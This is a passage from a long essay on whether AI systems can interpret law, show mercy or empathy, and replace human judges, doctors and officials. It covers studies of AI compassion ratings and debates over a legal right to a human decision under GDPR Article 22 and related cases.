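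Mercy is harder to test than equity, because nobody is owed it, so no particular merciful decision is the correct one. Researchers could still check whether judges show mercy equally often to defendants of different races whose circumstances are otherwise the same.

### Can a model find out what the law means?

Scoring judges on whether they follow the law assumes we know what the law means, and some American judges hope language models can help them work that out. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He suggested that models trained on large amounts of everyday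 writing could help show how ordinary people understand a word.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that using a language model to interpret legal terms cannot make legal interpretation objective. Their example is the standard one of a park sign that reads "no vehicles". Legal scholars Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT to estimate how many people would call a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle. They tried different prompts until the answers were close enough to a survey of real people. Pruss and Allen reply that this reconstructs a result the researchers had already decided was correct. Besides, the judges who favour this approach want to know what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding who is reasonable is partly a value judgement.

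Their next objection is that somebody has to decide how much context to give the model, and this choice can determine the answer. Pruss and Allen accept that the results might be more consistent if every judge used one model and one prompt, but whoever wrote the prompt and trained the model would then make the choices out of the parties' sight. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, similarly describes choosing a language model as an exercise of legal judgement.

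They also object that even a perfect prediction of public opinion would have no authority. A court that asked a hundred people whether a girl on a bicycle had broken the park's rule would be letting a poll decide her case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that a computer can produce the words of an interpretation, but that its supporters have not explained what would make those words a legitimate legal act.

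These objections count against claims of objectivity more than against using a model at all. Pruss and Allen point out that judges also pick convenient dictionary definitions, and Newsom wanted models to be only one tool among several. But models leave something out, as one of his later cases shows. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, and in their answers it consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device.

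People may use the phrase in exactly that way, but their usage doesn't settle whether a robber who keeps a cashier still with a gun deserves the same extra punishment as one who uses rope. Aristotle's judge would ask what the lawmakers were trying to punish. A court could ask a model the same question, but the answer would be a judgement about the law's purpose, and the court could no longer present it as evidence of how people speak.

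### The 2026 debate over robot judges

In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in the Daily Telegraph that AI should never replace human judges (reported in Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). He accepts that AI can help judges get through large amounts of material, especially in complex fraud cases. But he says that judging is more than logic, that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important", and that AI cannot empathise. He also expects people to accept an unwelcome decision less readily from a machine.

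The lawyer Zoe McCallum argued the opposite in a debate speech. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) published an edited version in November that may not reflect her own views. She argues that an AI judge would be consistent because it could know every reported case and would never be tired or hungry. She mentions a famous study in which judges granted parole more often after lunch, but notes that other researchers contest it. She doubts that judges can tell from a witness's face who is lying. She also says that judges often construct their reasons after deciding, and hopes that research into the inner workings of AI will make its reasoning easier to check. Finally, she argues that a machine could be quick. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some people were waiting three to five years for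 trial.

Spamann and Klöhn's judges are a problem for Sumption's view because they seem to have had the kind of emotional response he values, and it affected their decision on a point of law. He needs some way to tell the responses that improve a judgement from those that distort it. Downes (2026), replying to McCallum, defends human judges differently, saying that people sense countless differences between cases that they cannot name. That may be true, but a judge who cannot name what she is responding to cannot easily check whether it is something irrelevant, such as the defendant's accent.

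McCallum has a strong point about written reasons, since the same judges' opinions left out the factor that seems to have influenced them. But Posner makes the same complaint about AI, that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, and McCallum concedes that the research she relies on is contested. Her argument from consistency works well when the rule is right, but when the rule gives the wrong result, a perfectly consistent judge will jail every defendant who was in hospital.

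Her best argument is that models would reduce delay, since waiting five years for a trial is bad for nearly everyone involved. But a court could use models to save time without handing them every case. For example, Katz and Zamir's results suggest that it could ask a model what the law requires and, separately, what would be just, then send the case to a judge whenever the answers differ. The thirty-year-old's case would probably reach a judge. The burglar's would not, because three years is both what the law requires and what he deserves. This arrangement might therefore preserve some equity but lose mercy altogether.

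### Could a machine show mercy?

The closest evidence comes from contract experiments described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. People sometimes gave up their legal rights, and even shared a loss, when the other side had fallen on hard times. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. It is an old model, and a developer could surely train a new one to be more lenient, but it is harder to say whether that leniency would be mercy.

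A judge who spares a burglar seems to give up, on the public's behalf, a punishment that the public was entitled to impose. She may face some criticism for leniency, but she loses little else, because the burglar did not rob her and the sentence is not her property. A lender who forgives a debt loses the money, and a victim who forgives an attacker gives up a grievance. If mercy required a personal sacrifice like theirs, hardly any judge could show it. So the fact that a program loses nothing by taking a year off a sentence is not enough to show that it can't be merciful.

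A machine could also spare the burglar if the public had authorised it to do so. Without that authority, the program would be waiving a punishment it had no right to waive, like a bank's software cancelling loans without the bank's permission.

Motive is a more serious obstacle to machine mercy than sacrifice, because mercy has to come from concern for the person. A typing error that cuts a prison sentence from three years to two is not mercy, and neither is a judge's decision to suspend a sentence because she wants to go home early. Whether a machine could be merciful therefore depends on the earlier dispute between Véliz and Semler. If Véliz is right that a being without feelings values nothing, a machine can be lenient but not merciful. Semler's argument suggests that a state that steers behaviour towards somebody's good can count as caring even if it isn't felt. If so, a machine might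 one day be merciful, even though it gives up nothing of its own.

It would still be hard to authorise a program to show mercy. If the legislature tells it to suspend the sentence of any burglar with a dying parent, every such burglar can demand a suspended sentence, and the program can apply this milder rule without mercy. If the legislature instead lets the program decide when to be merciful, and one model decides every case as uniformly as current models answer, lawyers will soon learn which facts lead to leniency. Its mercy will then work like a rule that nobody voted for. The program could vary its answers at random, but then a burglar would avoid prison through luck rather than mercy.

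Some people would welcome the milder rule because it would treat all burglars with dying parents alike, even those who come before a severe judge, and because anyone could read it and object to it. But it has a weakness that Aristotle found in every rule, which is that the people who write it cannot list all the situations in which a decent person would relent. A rule about parents would not cover a burglar who is the only person able to look after a dying neighbour.

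## Does a good decision-maker need empathy?

To see why a burglar's dying neighbour might be a reason for mercy, a judge needs some sense of what the neighbour's last weeks would be like without the burglar. Most people would call this empathy, but they also use the word for sharing someone's distress and for caring about it. A program might be able to do one of these without the others.

### Understanding, sharing and caring

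Suppose a doctor has to tell a patient that her cancer has come back. The doctor might work out what the patient is feeling, perhaps noticing that she is more afraid for her children than for herself. Psychologists call this cognitive empathy. The doctor might also share the patient's fear, which is emotional empathy. Or the doctor might care about the patient for her own sake and want her to suffer less, which is usually called compassion or empathic concern.

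Understanding what people feel, sharing their feelings and caring about them often occur together, but they don't have to. In his Carnegie Council talk *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that con men and torturers can be very good at working out what people feel. A parent can comfort a child during a thunderstorm without being scared of thunder.

Writers on the subject also use the word "empathy" to mean different things. Bloom means sharing a feeling. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose experiments both sides cite, studied something much closer to caring. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) defines it as emotion directed at someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness.

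A system without feelings cannot share a person's feelings, but it can work out what they are, at least well enough to write a suitable reply. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses*, a March 2026 study of answers to questions from young melanoma survivors, ChatGPT averaged 6.36 for understanding and trust but 5.35 for emotional responsiveness. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a system without feelings could also care.

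### What feeling might add

One argument for empathy is that it helps a decision-maker notice what matters. A patient who keeps asking how long the drive to the hospital takes may be trying to say that she doesn't want to die there. A doctor who feels some of her dread may realise this sooner. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* describes a physician who knows exactly how to manage symptoms but struggles when a patient asks whether more treatment is worth enduring.

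But a feeling can also mislead the doctor about what the patient wants. Jenkins (2019), in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, described accidents in which saving the victim's life meant prolonging their suffering. People who took the victim's perspective were more willing to let the victim die than people who considered the case from a distance. They were also more willing to end a friend's life than a stranger's. Empathy made the suffering count for more. Whether it should have depends partly on what the victim wanted, which people can't learn just by imagining the pain.

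The doctor therefore still has to ask, and a program can ask too. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) mentions medical systems that question patients about their preferences or obtain their consent. But a program might lack the hunch that there is something to ask about.

Empathy might also be what makes people help. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* discusses an experiment of Batson's in which participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave early, which would have been enough for anyone who only wanted to stop feeling upset, but those who felt strong concern for Elaine tended to stay and help.

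Experiments with money are less consistent. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people who saw a suffering person and were encouraged to empathise gave that person over 70% of their money. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, 474 people chose between splitting money equally and keeping 80% of it. About 37% of those encouraged to empathise split it equally, compared with 31% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The encouragement had raised their empathy only modestly, so perhaps suffering has to be vivid before it changes what people do.

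Bloom agrees that people need some emotional push to do good, but says that guilt, concern for their reputation or a wish for a better world can provide it. Software can process files without such a push, but its makers need a reason to build something that serves patients well, and caring about patients would be a good one.

### Obstacles in principle

The remaining argument is that empathy is part of what patients seek. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather use it to argue that AI cannot replace human empathy in healthcare, however good the engineering becomes. According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they think simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve empathy from a human.

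The claim that empathic AI is impossible matters only where patients need more than understanding. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that what patients need depends on the AI's job. An AI care assistant may only have to be helpful, but patients in therapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness need to feel truly cared for, and those who do tend to have better health. The paper reports the view, drawn partly from Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, that these patients must perceive that the carer understands and respects them, and wants to help because their well-being matters in itself.

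A program that convincingly fakes empathy could make a patient feel cared for, so requiring that feeling does not by itself rule out AI. The case against AI therefore has to rest mostly on the moral claim. If the program does not care about her, a hospital that lets her believe it does is deceiving her. Experiments suggest that telling her the truth would make her feel less cared for, but would not remove the feeling entirely.

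### Sympathy from a machine

For *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first two studies, the human replies came from five lay people whom a panel had chosen from a group of ten for their compassion. In the last two, they came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In all, 556 people read pairs of replies and rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale.

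| Who wrote the human replies | Raters | AI's lead when authors were hidden | AI's lead when authors were named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected lay people | 54 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Selected lay people | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | not tested | 0.50 |

The AI's lead in the first study was 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. In the third study, raters preferred the AI's reply to the volunteer's 74% of the time when they didn't know who had written each one, and 62% when they did. Raters in the fourth study also scored understanding, validation and caring separately. The AI's lead was largest for caring, where it scored 3.24 and the volunteers scored 2.69.

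Five volunteers are too few to represent trained responders in general, and these five were trained to talk by phone, not to write. The raters were also judging replies to other people's problems. But medical studies have found similar results. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, covers eight studies that measured empathy. In one, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to questions from an internet forum as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of doctors' answers. One other study found no significant difference.

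The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* attributes such results to doctors' working conditions, and calls for research on missed diagnoses and patients' health instead of more ratings. Those conditions may explain why doctors score badly, but the explanation doesn't help a patient who gets a curt reply.

Unlike these studies, in which the AI and the humans wrote different replies, Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the wording the same. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, it presented AI-generated replies as the work of either a person or an AI. Participants found identical replies more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately, according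 to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Participants also thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

As the table shows, naming the authors reduced the AI's lead by 0.38 points in the second study and 0.45 in the third, about half of it in each case. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) in which people received replies about their own situations. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

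More recently, in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) ran four studies in which 691 participants chose between human and AI replies. Participants chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and thought more effort had gone into them. They rated the AI replies 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale when ordinary students wrote the human replies, but only 0.18 points higher when the researchers used human replies selected for quality or written by crisis responders.

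In the last of these studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each. Those who had chosen both later rated one human reply and one AI reply. The AI's replies scored about a quarter of a point higher. However, the two replies were to different problems, each sent to the source the person had chosen for it. People may have chosen humans for the problems where comfort is hardest to give, so some of the difference may come from the problems themselves.

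Wanting somebody to care is a reasonable motive for choosing the human. Suppose a friend sends you a moving letter of condolence, and you learn that her assistant wrote it and signed her name. The words are as good as before, but the letter is no longer evidence that your friend spent an evening thinking about you. Readers learn something similar from the label on a reply. Some of the preference may instead be a more general dislike of machines, as Wenger and colleagues acknowledge.

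*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy shouldn't depend on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't recognise it. That seems right, but it also limits what the ratings can show. If people can misjudge whether someone cares about them, a patient can feel cared for when nobody does. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom et al., 2024) argues that expressions of empathy can help people whether or not the AI feels anything. This is plausible for comfort, which even a recorded lullaby can give, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether anyone at the hospital cares what happens to her.

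### Who gets the sympathy?

Empathy is harder to defend when helping one patient means making another wait. Bloom compares it to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. He thinks we often point it at the wrong people, because we feel more for those who are attractive or who resemble us. In one brain-scanning study he describes, football fans watched a man receive a shock. Brain areas associated with pain responded when the fans thought the man supported their own team. When they thought he supported the rival team, this response dropped and areas associated with pleasure became active.

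Empathy also doesn't respond to the number of people affected. Bloom imagines a vaccine programme that saves many children but makes one girl fatally ill. The public would grieve for her and probably close the programme, because nobody can empathise with children who would have died but didn't. He cites experiments in which people cared more about one identified person than about eight, although later attempts to replicate this kind of result have had mixed success.

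A well-known 1995 study by Batson and colleagues tested how empathy affects fairness. Participants read about Sheri Summers, a child with a painful terminal illness. She was on a waiting list for a treatment that could ease her pain, and the children ahead of her had waited longer or were in greater need. The researchers told some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to be objective. Each participant could then move her up the list, which would make other children wait longer. About three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with one-third of the others, according to The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain*, a review of Bloom's book.

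In a companion experiment, participants assigned workers to tasks, and those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Afterwards, those who had shown favouritism agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy had led them to act against their idea of fairness without changing it.

These results support Bloom's criticism of empathy, but they also create a problem for him because he wants to replace empathy with compassion. Imagining how Sheri felt might have made participants share her pain, care about her, or both, and Batson's explanation was that they cared. If he is right, compassion can also lead people to move a child up a list unfairly. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes Bloom's description of compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". The distance seems to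 matter more for fairness than the kindness does. The American Scholar's reviewer also complains that Bloom tends to call an action compassionate whenever he finds it reasonable, which biases the comparison in compassion's favor.

The other children on the list needed *impartial concern*, which gives everyone's suffering the same weight. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, think that empathy can help to produce it. They accept, in reply to Bloom and another critic, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, that we naturally empathise more with people close to us and cannot empathise with large numbers of people. But they argue that imagining what somebody feels is partly voluntary, so we can choose to imagine the feelings of people we would otherwise overlook. One of Batson's participants could have stopped to imagine the child whom Sheri would displace. That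 might work for a list of five children, but nobody could do it for four hundred.

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for combining empathy with reasoning. The researchers studied people who had given a kidney to a stranger and "effective altruists", who use evidence to direct much of their income or career towards saving the most lives. According to Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'*, empathy and reasoning each predicted more generous help, and people who scored high on both tended to help most fairly. Because this was a survey of unusually generous people, it cannot show that greater empathy would make an ordinary official fairer.

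A points table avoids the problem because it gives Sheri the same place on the list whether or not anyone has read her story. A language model might not avoid it, because although it has no feelings, it has learned from the writing of people who have them. Emotional stories have shifted models' moral judgements even when the stories were irrelevant.

### A doctor, an official and a judge

Sharing a patient's fear is probably the least useful kind of empathy for a doctor delivering bad news. Bloom recalls taking his uncle, who had cancer, to several doctors. The ones his uncle liked were calm, clear and respectful, and did not echo his anxiety. Doctors who absorb every patient's suffering are also likely to burn out. Understanding the patient helps more, because the doctor can then judge when to stop talking and whether the patient wants to hear how long she has left.

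But a patient also wants to be told by someone who cares. Caring is part of the doctor's role here, as well as a way to choose better words. A program could help the doctor prepare for the conversation, and the ratings suggest that many doctors would benefit. Reading out a script the program wrote would be riskier, since people value a reply less when they suspect that AI helped write it. Some patients might still prefer the program, since about a quarter of the participants in two of Wenger and colleagues' studies chose AI most of the time.

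The official who ranks a waiting list needs impartial concern. Feeling for whichever applicant wrote the most moving letter would make the ranking worse and penalise people who write badly. The people who set the criteria need to understand the applicants' lives, because someone who doesn't know what constant pain does to sleep, work and marriage may give it too few points. Once they have chosen the criteria well, software can apply them without caring about anybody, and every applicant will still benefit from the concern that went into them. An official who has to tell an applicant that she will wait another year, however, needs much of the empathy a doctor needs.

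To decide whether a threat was serious or a shove was self-defence, a judge has to work out what the victim feared and what the defendant meant. Sharing their feelings is more dangerous than understanding them, because the result depends on whose feelings she shares. Bloom and his colleagues told people about an imaginary atrocity in which captors tortured and killed journalists. The more empathy people had, the more willing they were to retaliate with force.

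Empathy for a wrongdoer can have the opposite effect. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, a 2026 experiment with 27 people, participants received the smaller share of money split 90–10. When they felt concern for the person who had treated them unfairly, they rated the split as fairer (2.2 instead of 1.2) and felt less outrage (4.9 instead of 6.3). The experiment was small and did not involve a trial, but like the war crimes appeal, it gives judges a reason to be suspicious of their own sympathies.

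Appointing more or less empathetic judges might not solve this. In *When the killing has been done*, more empathetic people felt more negatively towards killers and judged the killings less acceptable, but they did not choose harsher or milder punishments. A judge's sentence may depend more on whose story she has just heard than on how empathetic she is in general. She can partly correct for this by asking whether she would pass the same sentence if the victim had been the likeable one.

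To decide guilt, a judge needs understanding and impartiality, and a system without feelings might eventually have enough of both. To choose a sentence, she also needs concern for the people it will affect, including those outside the courtroom. For most sentences, that concern could come from the people who wrote the sentencing guidelines, as it can for a waiting list. But to spare a burglar out of mercy, a judge would have to care about him herself.

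## Is a person owed a decision by another human being?

Catherine Taylor was denied federal housing assistance in Arkansas because an automated background check, which gathered data from the web, had wrongly flagged her. One official then took the trouble to look into the result and found the mistake. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told this story in 2016. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks it is perhaps the most powerful case for giving people a right to have a human decide about them, though he rejects that right.

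Perhaps the housing office owed Taylor a correct decision, and it happened to take a person to get one. In that case, a second program that caught the mistake would have served her just as well. Or perhaps the office owed her a person's judgement even if the check had been right.

*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms that a right to a human decision could take. Under a right to *contest*, the office could run its check but would have to let Taylor take the refusal to an official with the power to reverse it. Under a right to *opt out*, she could ask for an official to handle her application from the start. Under a right to *exclude machines*, the office could not let software make this kind of decision for anyone, including applicants who would prefer it. The paper reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the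 European Union, the United States and others have endorsed some version of the right. Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which Taylor could not have enforced in court.

### What the law says

The best-known legal version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

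An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't entitle them to a human decision from the start. The article sets stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

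Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators say that a decision with only token human involvement still counts, and that the reviewer needs real authority to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

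Eight EU member states and the United Kingdom have their own legislation specifically covering solely automated decisions, according to Green (2022) in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations, so Article 22 would not help the thirty-year-old defendant, but a separate directive places similar restrictions on criminal law enforcement.

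Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Final talks cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The original Article 22 was therefore still law at the start of December 2026.

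The United States has no equivalent. The closest is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. He objected that he could not examine how the tool worked and that its prediction relied on data about groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, reasoning that the tool used only public records and information he had supplied, so he could deny or explain it. But the court held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. It also required that judges receive a list of warnings about the tool.

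Huq reads *Loomis* as ruling out fully automated bail. That reading seems too broad, since the case was about sentencing and is binding only in Wisconsin. He is more convincing when he suggests that the constitutional right to a jury would probably stop a machine from deciding whether somebody is guilty.

### What a machine might fail to give

Defenders of a right to a human decision often appeal to dignity. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane, partly because this would treat people as objects. Someone might object on the same grounds to a program that sorts applicants by their data, but a clerk who adds up points from a table does that too, and few would call it an affront. The word "dignity" also has several meanings. Huq cites a survey that found the US Supreme Court using it in five senses. Defenders need to explain what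 respect requires and why a program can't provide it.

One answer is that respect requires a hearing. The program lacked information that Taylor could have given about herself, so letting her speak would have made the decision more accurate. The legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan thinks a hearing also treats a person as an equal citizen who can answer for her conduct, and that the law's moral claim to her allegiance depends on this. On his view, a defendant should have a hearing even if nothing she says could change the result.

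Language models complicate this argument. Unlike a points table, a model can read the defendant's account of the hospital stay, ask about the discharge date and change its recommendation. If being heard only requires that what you say can affect the outcome, a model can hear you, possibly better than a hurried judge. But no model can hear you if being heard requires a fellow citizen to consider what you said.

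A person who is given reasons for a decision against her can check the facts, appeal, or come to accept it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer adds that giving reasons is "a way of showing respect for the subject". Models and judges can both write clear reasons that may not be what produced their decisions. The remaining difference is that a judge who signs an opinion commits herself to it, and other people can hold it against her if she decides the next similar case differently.

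The last argument is that people should be judged by someone who shares their condition. A human judge can be arrested, lose a home and grow old, and she lives under the same laws as the people she sentences. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to be judged, which they call role-reversibility. A program doesn't meet this requirement, because it could never serve a jail sentence like the ones it orders.

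Few judges are at much risk of sleeping in a cell or applying for public housing, so this argument works better as a claim about equal standing under the law than as a claim about shared experience. Even if a judge has never been poor, another judge can jail her for driving drunk.

Keith Swisher draws a similar conclusion in *The Moral Gaps in Legal Machines*, a paper forthcoming in the UMKC Law Review. He argues that AI cannot make moral judgements because of its deficiencies, including its lack of moral relations with anybody. He thinks that until these deficiencies are fixed, AI should not replace judges and lawyers, and people should supervise it closely.

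When a court convicts a burglar and sentences him to three years, it also blames him on behalf of the community he wronged. On the accounts of blame associated with the philosophers P. F. Strawson and T. M. Scanlon, blaming someone is something people do within a relationship, like resenting a friend's betrayal. A program has no such relationship with the burglar, so on these accounts it could not blame him, even if it printed the word "guilty".

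The legal theorist Lawrence Solum replies on Legal Theory Blog that Swisher's objection works only if such accounts are right, and that Swisher does not argue that they are. Swisher concedes that machines can satisfy John Stuart Mill's account, which ties blame to punishment. Solum adds that a consequentialist, who judges a practice by its results, could agree that machines lack moral relations but deny that this matters. Even if Swisher is right, his argument applies best to convictions and sentences, since a housing office is not supposed to be blaming anyone when it turns down an application.

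### Huq's case against the right

Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and thinks none is sufficient. He discusses only decisions by the state, mainly high-volume ones with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare decisions.

He begins with accuracy, and finds that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do. Accuracy therefore doesn't give everyone a reason to demand a human decision, as it would if people made fewer errors. He takes seriously that machine errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but returning to human decisions would not cure that, because human errors can be just as uneven and more numerous.

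Huq also considers the interests of the person affected. He doubts that people get much dignity from appearing before an official who ranks them in a hurry, perhaps dislikes them, and hears about their failings in public. A machine that passes no judgement on them might be less humiliating. He also thinks that most defendants already find the criminal justice system about as baffling as an algorithm. Mercy cannot be the basis of a right, because nobody is entitled to it. The only interest left may be a wish to deal with a human. Huq compares this wish to an aesthetic preference and suspects that our children will not share it.

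The person might instead want to supply facts that the machine lacked, as Taylor could have done. Huq replies that reviewers will also hear from people whom the machine rightly refused. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and he expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Reviewers who cannot tell the two groups apart may add more errors than they remove. If too many appeals succeed because the program ignores something important, he would rather fix the program for everybody.

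His main example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the mandatory guidelines advisory, which in effect added human discretion to a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This is good evidence that discretion makes sentences less consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them less just, because the old guidelines might have been consistently too harsh.

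The third ground is that the state owes people decisions that come with reasons and treat them as individuals. Huq answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that people build reasons into a program when they choose its data and its goal.

Huq uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith to discuss treating people as individuals. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes that it is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state holds someone responsible for a past act, because punishing people based on odds gives them no reason to behave. He thinks it matters much less for predictions, which the state mostly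 uses machine learning to make.

That distinction may not help the thirty-year-old much. The score predicts a missed hearing, but the court responds by locking the defendant up, and a month in jail is just as unpleasant whether the court calls it punishment or prevention.

Finally, Huq considers effects on society as a whole. Requiring a person makes it more expensive for the state to use its power, so the state may use it less. Human decisions also let the law develop through new cases, and they might keep power from concentrating among those who own the data. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor way to address them, because it works only when scattered and often vulnerable people choose to use it. Audits or limits on concentrated power would be more direct.

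He proposes replacing that right with a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision*. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he says more research is needed to work out what this requires. On this view, Taylor's complaint should be about the quality of the checking system. Even a sound system will make some mistakes, just as criminal courts convict some innocent people despite a demanding standard of proof.

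Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, agrees with nearly all of this in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He points to eBay, whose automated system for settling disputes apparently works so well that customers who use it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He expects people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, much as Lobel already does. Like Huq, he makes an exception for fundamental choices between values.

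In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl also concludes that the right has failed, whether its purpose was accuracy or dignity. But he wants to protect human agency by other means, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop" as well as inside it. In the county's case, that might mean letting residents help decide whether to buy a score, giving defendants a way to challenge it afterwards, and letting a regulator order the county to stop using it. Huq would probably welcome the regulator, and the two differ more in emphasis than in their conclusions about Article 22.

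### A reply to Huq

The best reply is that Taylor's flag was an error of fact, while most of Huq's evidence about reviewers concerns predictions, such as whether an offender will reoffend. People who overrule scores do often make those predictions worse. But checking whether a record is correct takes a different skill from predicting what somebody will do next year, and there is much less reason to think that officials are bad at it.

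Whether human review reduces errors depends on how often the reviewer accepts appeals she should reject. Suppose a check refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 40 ask for a review, and so do 200 of the people it rightly refused. The reviewer recognises 90% of the genuine complaints, which corrects 36 errors. If she wrongly accepts 5% of the other 200 appeals, she adds 10 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 24. If she wrongly accepts 30%, she adds 60, and the total rises to 74. In this example, review reduces errors as long as fewer than 18% of the undeserving appeals succeed. An official with access to the original records could probably stay below that rate, but one with only a hunch about each applicant's character might not.

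Huq prefers audits to individual reviews, but auditors look for patterns, and one person's faulty record may not be part of one. Somebody has to complain before anyone checks that record. Huq partly accepts this, allowing that individual cases might help diagnose wider problems, so the calibrated program he wants may depend on the reviews he considers wasteful.

He also admits that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component for the foreseeable future. This may concede more than he seems to think. He counts bail as a prediction, but even if a grid already settles how much risk justifies jail, somebody still has to make an ethical judgement about whether the defendant is a case its designers failed to anticipate.

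His reasons for excluding machines from such decisions are now less convincing than the rest of his argument. He wrote in 2020 about programs that find patterns in past data. Current language models can identify most of the considerations that bear on a moral question, so if they should not make the final decision, the reason can't simply be that they are unable to address the question.

Huq does not find Allan's remaining claim, about equal citizens, compelling, but he says in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to it. The claim has little force when a program renews a parking permit and most force when the state jails or condemns someone. In those cases the state demands that a citizen submit to the community's judgement, and it seems fair for the citizen to ask that a member of the community make that judgement.

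The reply therefore supports something narrower than a general right to a human decision. People could contest any serious decision before an official who can check the facts, and a human would have to take responsibility for sending anyone to jail. If this arrangement led to more errors, its defenders would still have to say how many they would accept.
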